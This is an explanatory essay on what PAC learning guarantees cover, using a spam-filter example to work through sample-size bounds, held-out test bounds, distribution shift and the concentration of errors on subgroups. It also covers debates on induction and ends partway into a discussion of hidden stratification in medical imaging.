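# What PAC learning guarantees cover, and the errors they permit outside the training distribution

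## What does a PAC guarantee promise?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of how a computer program can learn a rule from labelled examples. Leslie Valiant introduced the model in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) counts that paper among the works that founded computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning algorithms. A typical result in the field, called a PAC guarantee, is that a program given enough examples will with high probability find a rule that makes few errors on new cases from the same source.

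### The parts of a learning problem

Suppose an office wants a program to filter its spam. Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz's textbook draft *Machine Learning* opens with the same task. The program describes each message by twenty yes/no attributes, such as whether it contains a link, whether the sender is in the address book, and whether the subject line is all capitals. An input x is a row of twenty answers, so there are 2^20 possible inputs, a little over a million. A true labelling rule f gives each input its correct label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The learning algorithm, or learner, has no access to f. It picks a classifier from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidates that someone fixed before looking at any data.

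Some rows turn up daily and others never. The training distribution P gives every row the probability that the next message will have it, and the learner does not know P either. It receives only m training examples, each of them an independent draw from P together with its label under f. From these it produces a classifier h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh draw from P:

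err(h) = Pr_{x∼P}[h(x) ≠ f(x)]

The error therefore weights each misclassified row by its probability under P. A classifier that is wrong on half a million rows has an error of 0.001 if those rows together account for one message in a thousand. If a classifier is wrong on a single row, but that row describes a newsletter that makes up 5 percent of the mail, its error is 0.05.

In Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz's definition, a class H is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm, and a number of examples m that depends only on H, ε and δ, such that for every distribution P and every true rule f that some member of H matches perfectly, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier h with err(h) ≤ ε. Because the same m works for every distribution, nobody has to know or model how the office's mail is distributed. The literature calls such a guarantee distribution-free,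 a term that is easy to misread. P can be any distribution, but the training and test cases must both come from it, as Gourdeau (2023) explains in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*.

The parameters ε and δ allow for different kinds of failure. The confidence parameter δ limits the probability of drawing a training sample so unrepresentative that the learned classifier's error exceeds ε. The office might happen to collect its examples in a week without spam, for instance, or receive the same message over and over, and no algorithm can learn much from such a sample. Once training is over, the classifier either meets the ε bound or doesn't, and δ is not the probability that the filter mislabels a particular message.

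The error bound ε allows for the fine detail that even a representative finite sample misses. Servedio points out that a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out rare corner cases and be exactly right. Valiant illustrated the point with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. He proved that 200(S + ln 100) draws are enough that, with probability above 99 percent, the types missing from the sample make up no more than 1 percent of the marbles. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. A type that makes up half a percent of the urn may still be absent from the sample.

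In Valiant's own version of the model, the learner drew only positive examples, could ask an oracle whether a given input was an instance of the concept, and had one parameter for both error and confidence. Later authors settled on random examples, both positive and negative, and separate parameters ε and δ.

### Why a finite class is learnable

Suppose that H is finite and contains a classifier that agrees with f everywhere (the realizable setting). The learner can therefore always output a classifier from H that fits all its training examples, and we assume that it does. How many examples does it need before that classifier is probably good?

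Call a classifier bad if its error exceeds ε, and fix one bad classifier before any data arrive. On a single random example it gives the correct label with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so the probability that it gets all m of them right is at most

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

This calculation does not apply directly to h, because the learner chooses h after seeing the data and chooses it precisely for fitting them. A bad classifier could be the lucky one among many. The remedy is to ask for more: that no bad classifier anywhere in H fits the whole sample. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, puts the chance that at least one of several events happens at no more than the sum of their separate chances. There are at most |H| bad classifiers, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most

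|H| e^(−εm)

If none does, whatever the learner outputs is good. Setting this quantity to at most δ and solving for m gives the bound:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the whole proof in one short paragraph. The proof relies on independence to multiply the probabilities, and it uses P twice, as the source of the examples and in the definition of error.

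For the spam filter, let H be the class of conjunctions: rules that call a message spam when it meets every condition on some list, such as "contains a link and the sender is not in the address book". Each of the twenty attributes can appear on the list as a yes, appear as a no, or be absent, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the bound gives

m ≥ 100 × (21.97 + 3.00) ≈ 2,497

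About 2,500 labelled messages are enough to choose among 3.5 billion rules, though they cover at most a quarter of a percent of the possible rows. A simple procedure that Servedio calls the elimination algorithm finds a rule that fits the sample. It starts with a list of all forty conditions, a yes and a no for each attribute. This starting list contradicts itself, so it labels everything legitimate, but counting it as one more rule doesn't change the arithmetic. For every spam message in the sample, the algorithm removes the conditions that the message fails. It never removes a condition of the true rule, because every spam message meets all of them. The learned list is therefore at least as strict as the true one, so the filter can let spam through but never blocks a legitimate message.

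Greater confidence requires relatively few extra examples, because δ sits inside a logarithm. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the requirement from about 2,500 examples to about 3,600. Doubling the attributes to forty multiplies the number of rules by 3.5 billion but raises the requirement to only 4,700. Greater accuracy requires many more examples, since making ε ten times smaller multiplies the requirement by ten, to about 25,000.

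The bound also shows why the learner needs a restricted class. If H contains every possible labelling of the million rows, ln|H| is about 727,000 and the formula requires about 73 million examples, roughly seventy times the number of distinct rows. This class includes a classifier that fits the sample perfectly by repeating the sample's labels and answering "legitimate" everywhere else. Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz use a classifier of this sort to introduce overfitting, in which a classifier fits the training data perfectly but does poorly on new cases. The bound covers the amount of data needed, not the computing time. Servedio notes that finding a classifier that fits is often computationally hard for classes richer than conjunctions.

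### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

A bound that depends on the number of classifiers fails when there are infinitely many. Suppose the office scores each sender's reputation with a real number x, and the filter marks a message as spam when x ≤ a for some cut-off a. There is a classifier for every real a, so ln|H| is infinite, but the class is still easy to learn. Let the learner set its cut-off at the highest score among the spam messages in its sample. It then errs only on scores between its own cut-off and the true one. Consider the narrowest strip of scores that ends at the true cut-off and has probability at least ε under P. If at least one example falls in that strip, the error is at most ε, and the chance that all m examples miss it is at most (1 − ε)^m. So (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough, which is 300 at the values used above. The lecture slides *VC-dimension* (Mouzakis,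 2018) give nearly the same figure, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

Thresholds are learnable because they can produce few patterns of labels. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some classifier in the class produces that assignment. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have d = 1. A threshold can label a single point either way, but given two points u < v, it cannot label u as 0 and v as 1, because any cut-off that includes v also includes u. Intervals, which label everything between two end points as 1, have d = 2. An interval can cover both, neither, or either one of any two distinct points, but with three points it cannot cover the outer two without the middle one. Unions of up to s intervals have d = 2s. If the class allows any finite number of intervals, it can shatter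 sets of any size, so d is infinite.

Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases and under a mild technical condition, a class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite. They also showed that any learner whose output belongs to the class and fits the sample succeeds once m reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). This bound can far exceed the number of examples needed. For conjunctions over twenty attributes, d = 20 and the bound gives about 165,000 examples, while the direct count gave 2,500. Both numbers are sufficient, but fewer examples may be enough.

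Blumer and colleagues showed that every learner needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples to meet the guarantee for all distributions. For the filter, this lower bound is 297 examples. Their proof uses a distribution over only two inputs, one of which has probability ε. If the sample is smaller than the bound, the probability that it omits this rare input is greater than δ, and a learner that hasn't seen the input must guess its label.

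Subsequent work has closed most of the distance between the upper and lower bounds. Up to a constant factor, the best possible learner in the realizable setting needs

m ≈ (d + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples, a result that Steve Hanneke obtained in 2016. This is the d/ε form of the bound: the data requirement grows in proportion to the richness of the class and in inverse proportion to the error one will tolerate. Choosing just any classifier that fits may cost a further factor of ln(1/ε) on the first term, and *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) cites a construction by Bousquet and colleagues in which some such learners really do pay it. The cure turns out to be simple. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that it is enough to split the sample into three equal blocks, train one consistent classifier on each, and let the three vote. For very large neural networks,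 though, the standard theory has not explained the success that engineers see in practice, as Gourdeau acknowledges.

### When no classifier in the class is perfect

Real mail rarely obliges with a perfect conjunction. Two messages can give the same twenty answers when one of them is spam and the other is not, and in that case no function of the attributes labels both correctly. The agnostic setting drops the assumption that H contains a perfect rule. P now generates pairs, an input together with its label, and the error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from the label y. The promise becomes a relative one: with probability at least 1 − δ,

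err(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of err(h′) + ε

An agnostic guarantee with a small ε still allows a poor filter. If the best conjunction mislabels 15 percent of the office's mail, a learner that mislabels 16 percent meets the guarantee with ε = 0.01.

The data requirement changes too. In the realizable setting one mistake on the sample disqualifies a classifier. Here every candidate makes mistakes, and the learner has to tell a true error rate of 15 percent from one of 16. The tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed classifier and m independent examples, the share of mistakes in the sample differs from the true error by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Take t = ε/2 and apply the union bound over a finite class. If

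m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ))

then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in H has a sample error within ε/2 of its true error. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample, a method called empirical risk minimization. Its choice can look better than it is by ε/2, and the best classifier can look worse than it is by ε/2, so the choice is at most ε worse than the best. For the 3.5 billion conjunctions the requirement comes to about 513,000 examples, some two hundred times the realizable figure.

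The same change appears in bounds that use the VC dimension, d. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives the classic rates as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case and roughly (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case. No learner can improve on the agnostic rate by more than a constant factor. Empirical risk minimization attains the optimal rate in the agnostic case but can fall short of it in the realizable case, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

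### A guarantee from a held-out test set

Most people who build classifiers never compute a VC dimension. They set some labelled cases aside, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the cases set aside. Hoeffding's inequality turns that count into a guarantee as well, and a much simpler one. The classifier h is already fixed when the held-out cases come into play, so there is no union bound and the size of H drops out. Only the risk that the test flatters the classifier matters, which calls for the one-sided form of the inequality. With n independent test cases from P, with probability at least 1 − δ,

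err(h) ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122. A filter that mislabels 3 percent of 10,000 held-out messages therefore has a true error of at most about 4.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The margin is the same whether h is a conjunction or a neural network with billions of parameters. Halving it takes four times as many cases. A test with no mistakes gives a tighter bound. As in the finite-class proof, a classifier with error above ε classifies all n cases correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so 10,000 cases with no mistakes put the error below about 0.03 percent at the same confidence.

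The bound holds only if nobody used the test cases to choose h. If the office tries a thousand filters on the same 10,000 messages and keeps the one with the fewest errors, the union bound applies again with |H| = 1,000, and the margin grows from 1.2 points to 2.2. As with training guarantees, the cases must also be independent draws from the distribution in which the error is meant to hold, so 10,000 messages from this office's mail bound the error only on this office's mail.

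### What the promise leaves out

Both kinds of guarantee bound the classifier's error rate, which is an average over P. A trained classifier of this kind is a fixed function, so it is either right or wrong about a given row of answers, and if it is wrong, it will be wrong every time that row comes in. An error rate of 1 percent is the chance of a mistake on a message that has yet to be drawn at random from P. Once the message has arrived and the office knows what it contains, the guarantee no longer bounds the chance that the classifier is wrong about it.

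A PAC guarantee bounds only the total error over P, so it doesn't protect particular subsets. If an office gets 1 percent of its mail from overseas clients, a spam filter that discards all of that mail and handles the rest perfectly has an error of exactly 0.01, which meets the bound at ε = 0.01. The proofs don't limit how the errors are spread over P, and choosing a larger H or a smaller δ doesn't either.

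Finally, the guarantee limits error only under P. If the office merges with another firm and its mail begins to follow a different test distribution Q, an error of 0.01 under P implies nothing by itself about the error under Q. Valiant stated and accepted this limitation in 1984. His model requires the teacher's and learner's rules to agree on an overwhelming fraction of "only the natural inputs", and he called their behavior on unnatural inputs irrelevant.

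## Why must the test cases come from the training distribution?

The finite-class proof relies on the training examples coming from the same distribution that defines the error. Because they do, the chance that a classifier mislabels a training example equals its error. A bad classifier, one whose error exceeds ε, therefore mislabels each example with probability greater than ε, so a classifier that labels all m examples correctly probably has a low error.

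Now suppose that future cases come from a different test distribution Q, and write err_P(h) and err_Q(h) for the error of h under each. A bad classifier is now one with err_Q(h) > ε. The training examples still come from P, so the chance that h labels all m of them correctly is

(1 − err_P(h))^m

and err_Q(h) appears nowhere in this expression. If err_P(h) is zero, the chance is 1 for every m. Such a classifier can be wrong on every case from Q, and no amount of training data from P will expose it.

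Valiant's original proof relies on the same equality. His learner starts with a formula that is too strict and deletes clauses from it whenever a positive example contradicts them. The formula's error is the probability that it wrongly rejects the next positive example, and every such rejection triggers a deletion, so the error equals the probability of a deletion. While the error is high, deletions are frequent, and a long run without one is evidence that the error has become low. If the formula were used under Q while the examples came from P, mistakes and deletions would occur at different rates, and a long run without deletions would not be evidence of low error under Q.

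### A perfect filter that stops working

The elimination algorithm for conjunctions, which built the spam filter, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the true rule f is "contains a link and the sender is not in the address book", and another attribute records whether the message is in English. All of the office's mail is in English, so this attribute is always 1 under P.

The algorithm starts with a list of forty conditions and removes "is not in English" at the first spam message, which fails that condition. It keeps "is in English" because every spam message it sees is in English. Suppose the sample is varied enough to remove every other condition that isn't part of f. The algorithm then returns the rule h: "contains a link, and the sender is not in the address book, and the message is in English". The rules h and f agree on every message that P can produce, so err_P(h) is zero.

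Then the office merges with a firm in Montreal and starts receiving mail in French. A French message that comes from a stranger and contains a link is spam according to f, but h lets every such message through. If 30 percent of the merged firm's mail is French spam, err_Q(h) is at least 0.30, and if a batch is all French spam, the error on that batch is 1. The true rule is the same and still belongs to the hypothesis class. Only the mix of inputs has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift.

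More training data of the same kind would not have removed the superfluous condition. The bound required about 2,500 messages, but the condition would remain even after 2.5 million. A held-out test on 10,000 more messages from the old mail wouldn't have revealed the problem either. It would show no mistakes, and the office would correctly conclude that the error under P is tiny.

A better algorithm would not have avoided the problem. Suppose that the true rule is either f or the stricter rule f′, which also requires spam to be in English. Both are conjunctions, and they give the same label to every message that P can produce, so the training sample can't show which of them is true. They disagree about every French message that contains a link and comes from a stranger. If a coin toss decides between f and f′, any learner will be wrong about such a message with probability one half, however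 much data from P and computing time it has. A learner that prefers the shortest list that fits would do well if f is true and badly if f′ is.

This can happen even if the attribute isn't constant. Suppose one message in 10,000 under P is French spam. A sample of 2,500 messages has about a 78 percent chance of containing none, in which case the condition remains. It adds 0.0001 to the filter's error under P, a hundredth of what ε = 0.01 allows. French spam is then a blind spot, a region of inputs where the classifier can be wrong without violating its guarantee because P gives the region little or no probability.

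One part of the guarantee still holds under Q. Valiant's 1984 definition has two conditions. First, the learned rule must never output yes where the true rule outputs no. This applies to every input, regardless of the distribution. Second, the learned rule may output no where the true rule outputs yes, but only on inputs that have a small total probability under the training distribution. The filter satisfies the first condition, so it will never block a legitimate message, in French or in English, as long as f is a conjunction of these attributes.

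### Distribution-free and distribution-invariant

A guarantee that works for any distribution sounds as if it ought to cover the Montreal mail. Bartlett and Williamson (1991), in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, separated two assumptions that are easy to run together here. The distribution-independence assumption is that the algorithm must be able to learn under an arbitrary distribution, and it is what "distribution-free" refers to. The distribution-invariance assumption is that the training examples have the same distribution as the cases the system meets in use. A PAC guarantee makes the first promise on the condition that the second assumption holds:

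for every P, a learner that trains on P probably does well on P.

The spam filter is a counterexample to a much stronger statement:

for every P and every Q, a learner that trains on P probably does well on Q.

Distribution-freeness is a property of the learning algorithm, not of the classifier it produces. The elimination algorithm would work well in Montreal if it were trained on Montreal's mail, but the filter it built from the old office's mail doesn't work there.

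The learner can do without assumptions about P only because the training and test cases both come from it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis illustrated this in SIAM News (2013) with a learner that must identify mammals from labelled examples of animals. Suppose 99.9 percent of the mammals in the distribution are platypuses and echidnas, which lay eggs. The learner will probably conclude that mammals must lay eggs. This rule is absurd by ordinary standards, but it meets the PAC guarantee because it is approximately correct on test cases from the same distribution. On a farm, the same rule would wrongly exclude every mammal.

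Bartlett and Williamson objected to both assumptions. They considered distribution-independence too stringent because it requires the learner to cope with distributions that no one would expect to meet. They proposed admitting only distributions that satisfy a "reasonableness" criterion with an adjustable parameter. This let them extend results for the uniform distribution to others, and they bounded the time that the perceptron, an early algorithm for finding a linear boundary between two classes, needs in this setting. They also called distribution-invariance unrealistic, and derived bounds on the number of examples needed when training and test distributions differ. Restricting the distributions makes the learner's task easier, while letting the training and test distributions differ makes it harder, so a model could include either change without the other.

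### Is the assumption a defect?

Servedio gives two reasons for assuming that training and test cases share a distribution. The assumption matches the usual practice in machine learning of training and testing on data from one source. It also fits the intuition that experience may be useful only in an environment like the one where it was gained. For example, an animal that has learned which plants to eat on the savannah may not benefit from that knowledge in a rain forest. Valiant (2013) takes the same view in *Probably Approximately Correct*, a book for general readers. He writes that induction is "not logically fail-safe" and that nobody should expect or require good generalization if the world suddenly changes. The example of f and f′ supports this view, since it shows that a learner can only guess without some connection between P and Q.

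Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the model leaves out an important kind of learning. He calls the requirement that training and test cases share a distribution the most serious drawback of the basic theorem. The model describes a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems, or an employer who uses a regression to find out what successful hires have in common. It does not describe how Einstein or Szilard predicted phenomena different in kind from anything yet seen. Good scientific explanations have what the physicist David Deutsch calls "reach", meaning that we can use them to work out what would happen even if the Sun suddenly disappeared. Aaronson considers it an open problem to find a mathematical model of this kind of learning.

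The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Valiant doesn't claim that his model covers scientific discovery. He distinguishes "theoryful" knowledge, such as using Newton's laws to predict an orbit, from "theoryless" skill, such as a child's ability to tell apples from balls. He intends the PAC model for the theoryless kind. He suggests that discoveries like Kepler's may be a by-product of the more basic ability to generalize. Aaronson considers explanations with reach the goal of science, so he sees a large gap in a theory of learning that omits them.

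In PAC terms, one possible source of reach is a very restrictive hypothesis class. Suppose a physicist considers only laws in which gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the only unknown is a constant of proportionality. An exact laboratory measurement fixes the constant, and therefore the prediction for every planet. Any two laws in this class that agree in the laboratory also agree about the planets, unlike f and f′, which agreed on all the old mail but disagreed on the new. The predictions for the planets are guaranteed to be correct only if the true law belongs to the class, which is a strong assumption that laboratory experiments alone can't confirm for the planets.

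Aaronson mentions work by Dana Angluin and others on models in which the learner can run something like a controlled experiment instead of waiting for random examples. For conjunctions, this removes the problem. The learner takes one spam message, changes a single attribute, and asks someone who knows the true rule to label the result. If the message becomes legitimate, the attribute's original value is one of f's conditions; if it is still spam, the attribute doesn't matter to f. After twenty questions, one for each attribute, the filter agrees with f on all of the million or so rows, so its error is zero under every Q. The oracle in Valiant's 1984 model could answer questions much like these, and he used it to strip positive examples down to their essential conditions when learning a richer class of formulas. The method requires someone who can reliably label messages that the office has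 never received.

### Does the assumption beg the question of induction?

David Hume asked what justifies an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, philosophers have attempted solutions, but a significant number accept his conclusion that there is none. Aaronson argues that the PAC theorem is relevant to this problem because it describes a nontrivial class of situations in which induction works with high probability.

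His example is a sample of 500 ravens, all black. Suppose someone proposed "all ravens are black" before looking at any. If more than 0.6 percent of ravens were some other color, the chance of seeing 500 black ones in a row would be less than 5 percent. We can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.4 percent of ravens are black, provided that "ravens" means ravens from the same distribution as the sample.

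In *Problem of induction without i.i.d*, a question on Philosophy Stack Exchange, Xodarap argues that a defense of induction that uses PAC learning begs the question. PAC learning assumes that past and future data come from the same distribution, which Xodarap says essentially means assuming that the future will be like the past.

Aaronson doesn't offer the theorem as a proof that induction is justified. If he did, the charge would be decisive, because the mathematics gives no reason to believe that Q = P. Records showing that the office's mail has been stable for ten years don't give one either, because inferring from them that it will be stable in the eleventh is itself an induction. Aaronson's essay lists the shared distribution among its assumptions, and he says at the outset that he does not claim to dissolve the problem of induction. In *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, Chris Granade's write-up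 of one of his lectures, Aaronson compared the assumption to a rule that a quiz should cover only what the class has covered, and told his students that some assumption about the future resembling the past was unavoidable.

The remaining result is conditional, but it is less trivial than the charge suggests. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, points out that a version of the problem of induction arises even for someone who grants that nature is uniform in the relevant way. Classes of infinite VC dimension are a precise example, since they are not learnable even when Q = P. A learner therefore needs a restricted class as well as a stable distribution. Strevens seems right that, if the stated circumstances hold, guarantees of this type solve *a* problem of induction, which need not be Hume's.

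Even in a stable world, the same observations can support conflicting predictions, as a 1955 riddle by Nelson Goodman shows. In Aaronson's version, one hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and another is that they are green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both. Like f and f′, the two hypotheses agree wherever P puts any probability and disagree elsewhere, so a learner that chose the green-then-blue hypothesis would still fully meet its PAC guarantee. Adding that hypothesis to a large class barely changes ln|H|, so the sample-size bound gives little reason to exclude it. Aaronson thinks that complexity theory contributes an insight about the riddle but does not solve it.

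### When a different training distribution is better

In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proved that a learner can do better by training on a distribution other than the test distribution. Earlier researchers had found fixed learning methods that do better with mismatched distributions, but those methods might have been poor ones. Pérez-Guijarro instead compared training distributions using the best polynomial-time learner for each. His proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Modern cryptography depends on them.

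The main construction hides a key in the labels. Inputs are strings of n bits, and each rule in the class has its own secret key, also n bits long. Anyone with the key can compute the labels quickly, but no efficient method can tell the labels from coin tosses without it. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each rule on just n special inputs, so that the label of the i-th special input is the i-th bit of the key.

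Let Q be uniform over all inputs. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 inputs, and only a hundred are special. A learner that trains on examples from Q will in practice never see a special input, and its predictions will be hardly better than guesses. Now let P be uniform over the hundred special inputs. A learner that trains on examples from P needs about 520 draws, on average, to see them all, and it can then read off the key and label every input correctly.

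This doesn't contradict the spam example, where the office's old mail could never show which of f and f′ was the true rule. Two rules in Pérez-Guijarro's class that agree on all the special inputs have the same key, so they agree everywhere, and training data from P can identify the true rule even though P covers almost none of Q.

The advantage is only in computing time. With at most 2^100 rules in the class, the finite-class bound shows that about 7,200 examples from Q itself contain enough information for an error of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but finding a key that fits them is hard. The learner also has to know in advance that certain labels spell out the key, and somebody has to pick a training distribution that reveals them. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that his example depends on some labelled inputs being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural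 examples exist. The result gives the office no reason to train its filter on another firm's mail.

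## How badly can a classifier do on hard cases without breaking its bound?

If the merger never happens and the office's mail keeps following P, the PAC guarantee applies, and with high probability the filter errs on at most 1 percent of messages. It can still err far more often on some kinds of message.

### The limit on a subset

Let A be any subset of the inputs, such as mail from overseas clients, and let P(A) be its probability under P. Write err_A(h) for the error within A, which is the probability that h mislabels a case from P given that the case falls in A. The overall error is a weighted average of the errors inside and outside A:

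err(h) = P(A) · err_A(h) + (1 − P(A)) · err_{outside A}(h)

The second term cannot be negative, so P(A) · err_A(h) is at most err(h), which is at most ε. Dividing by P(A) gives

err_A(h) ≤ ε / P(A)

A classifier reaches this limit when its overall error is exactly ε and all its errors fall in A. For ε = 0.01 the limits are:

| Share of cases in A | Highest error allowed within A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
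| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |

The filter that discards all overseas mail, which makes up 1 percent of the total, is an example of the last row. For subsets smaller than 1 percent, the formula gives a number above 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error there.

Counting examples gives the same figures. The conjunction filter needed about 2,500 examples for ε = 0.01. If A makes up 2 percent of the mail, only about 50 of those examples come from A, and the finite-class formula with m = 50 gives an error bound of (21.97 + 3.00)/50, or about 50 percent. So the guarantee within A is roughly what the learner would get from the examples in A alone. The other 2,450 may help in practice if the same regularities hold in both kinds of mail, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they will. To bring the limit within A down to 1 percent, the office would have to collect about 125,000 messages.

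The larger a classifier's overall error, the larger the group it can get entirely wrong. In the agnostic setting, a filter that mislabels 16 percent of the mail could be wrong about every message in a group that makes up 16 percent of it. The held-out test of 10,000 messages put the filter's error below 4.2 percent, but its error could still be nearly 84 percent on a group that makes up 5 percent of the mail.

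An imperfect classifier will get every example wrong on a test set built from its own mistakes. This failure matters only when the examples make up a group that people care about and can describe without looking at the classifier, such as a firm's foreign clients or the patients with a particular disease.

### A cut in slightly the wrong place

Errors concentrate even in the simplest learning problems. Suppose that each message has a suspicion score, that scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under P, and that a message is spam when its score is at least 0.5. The learner, a mirror image of the reputation filter described earlier, sets its cutoff at the lowest score among the spam messages in its sample, say 0.508.

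The filter now lets through all spam with scores from 0.5 up to 0.508, the range between the two cuts, and labels everything else correctly. Its error is 100 percent in that range and 0.8 percent overall. In the strip from 0.49 to 0.51, which contains 2 percent of the mail, the error is 0.008/0.02, or 40 percent, not far below the table's limit of 50 percent.

As with the reputation filter, 300 examples give 95 percent confidence that the error is at most 1 percent, because the chance that none of them falls between 0.50 and 0.51 is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. That figure depends on the learner always erring on the same side. Schapire and Lai (2014), in the lecture notes *COS 511*, consider a learner that can place its cut anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. That cut can be too high or too low, so the bound on the chance of failure doubles, and the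 same guarantee requires about 369 examples. Wortman Vaughan (2011), in *Introduction to the PAC Model*, derives the same bound for a learner that places its cut at the midpoint.

The cut at 0.508 is a little unlucky. With 300 examples, the gap between the cuts averages about 0.003, and only about 9 percent of samples produce a gap of 0.008 or more. With 30,000 examples, the average gap and the overall error are both a hundred times smaller, but the filter is still wrong about every message that falls in the gap.

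### Why errors gather on some cases

In the threshold problem, the errors occur near the true cut because the sample determines the labels farther away. If the sample includes a spam message with a score of 0.508, every message with a higher score must also be spam. Rules that fit the sample can disagree only about scores between the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam message, where the sample doesn't determine the labels.

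Real classifiers also make more errors on cases that closely resemble the opposite class. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network that detects hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network found 98.1 percent of the 643 fractures in the test set. It found every fracture in which the bone was moderately displaced, but only 90 percent of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle.

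Rarity is another reason. A sample of 2,500 messages has about an 8 percent chance (0.999^2500) of entirely missing a subset of probability 0.1 percent. On average it contains only 2.5 examples of the subset, which is little to learn from. Frequency also matters in models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sorted a thousand object categories into 25 bins by how often each appeared in the training captions. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in frequency. However, the test photographs came from a different collection than the training images, and that shift may account for some of the errors in the lowest bins.

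A third source of concentrated error is a feature that predicts the label in most cases but not in the subset. Suppose that in ordinary mail a link is a sure sign of spam. Delivery notices make up 5 percent of the mail. The genuine ones contain a tracking link, while the fakes have no link and ask for a reply. One in five notices is fake, so the fakes are 1 percent of all mail. If the other attributes don't help, the best conjunction is "contains a link and does not claim to be a delivery notice". It has an error of 1 percent and lets through every fake notice. More data can't improve it, because no conjunction catches both kinds of spam without blocking a lot of legitimate mail. A richer hypothesis class could express the exception, but the learner would still have to see enough fakes to find it.

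Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add poor labels to the list of causes. They tested a network that sorts X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal, trained on 13,942 cases from a dataset called MURA. A radiologist who checked the labels found that only 60 percent of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal". A learner that fits such labels well learns to overlook the disease. The realizable setting excludes this problem because it assumes that every training label is correct.

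The MURA results also show that common cases can be harder than rare ones. The study measures performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease, the most common of the three kinds of abnormality that the radiologist marked. It was 0.98 for metal hardware, the least common kind, because a screw or plate is easy to see and a few examples are enough.

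*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) found that rare episodes and hard ones only partly overlapped for a model that plans paths through city streets. The hard episodes, in which the model performed worst, made up 4.92 percent of the pool. Among rare episodes, 14.48 percent were hard, about three times the rate in the whole pool, but roughly three quarters of the hard episodes were not rare. The paper measured rarity within the pool it analyzed, which may not match rarity in the model's training data. If the same proportions held for an office's message filter, an office that looked for the filter's weak points only among unusual messages would miss most of them.

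### How an average score hides them

Suppose two filters each make 100 mistakes on 10,000 held-out messages. One spreads its mistakes evenly over the mail, and the other gets all 100 overseas messages wrong and everything else right. Both have a measured error of 1 percent and get the same bound on their true error, so the office can't tell from the total which filter fails on overseas mail.

Counting the mistakes on overseas mail separately can distinguish them, but that leaves only 100 cases. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality then grows from 1.2 points to 12, so a filter that mislabels 3 of the 100 could have a true error of 15 percent on overseas mail. Shrinking the margin back to 1.2 points requires 10,000 overseas messages, which means collecting about a million messages without selecting for overseas mail.

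The office must also know which group to count. Overseas mail is an obvious choice, but fake delivery notices become one only after someone has noticed them. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. Even where the groups are known, standard leaderboards seldom break their scores down by group, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how language models handle rare facts.

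### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues coined the term "hidden stratification" for when a labelled class contains unrecognized subsets that affect a model's performance. Their most troubling example is pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

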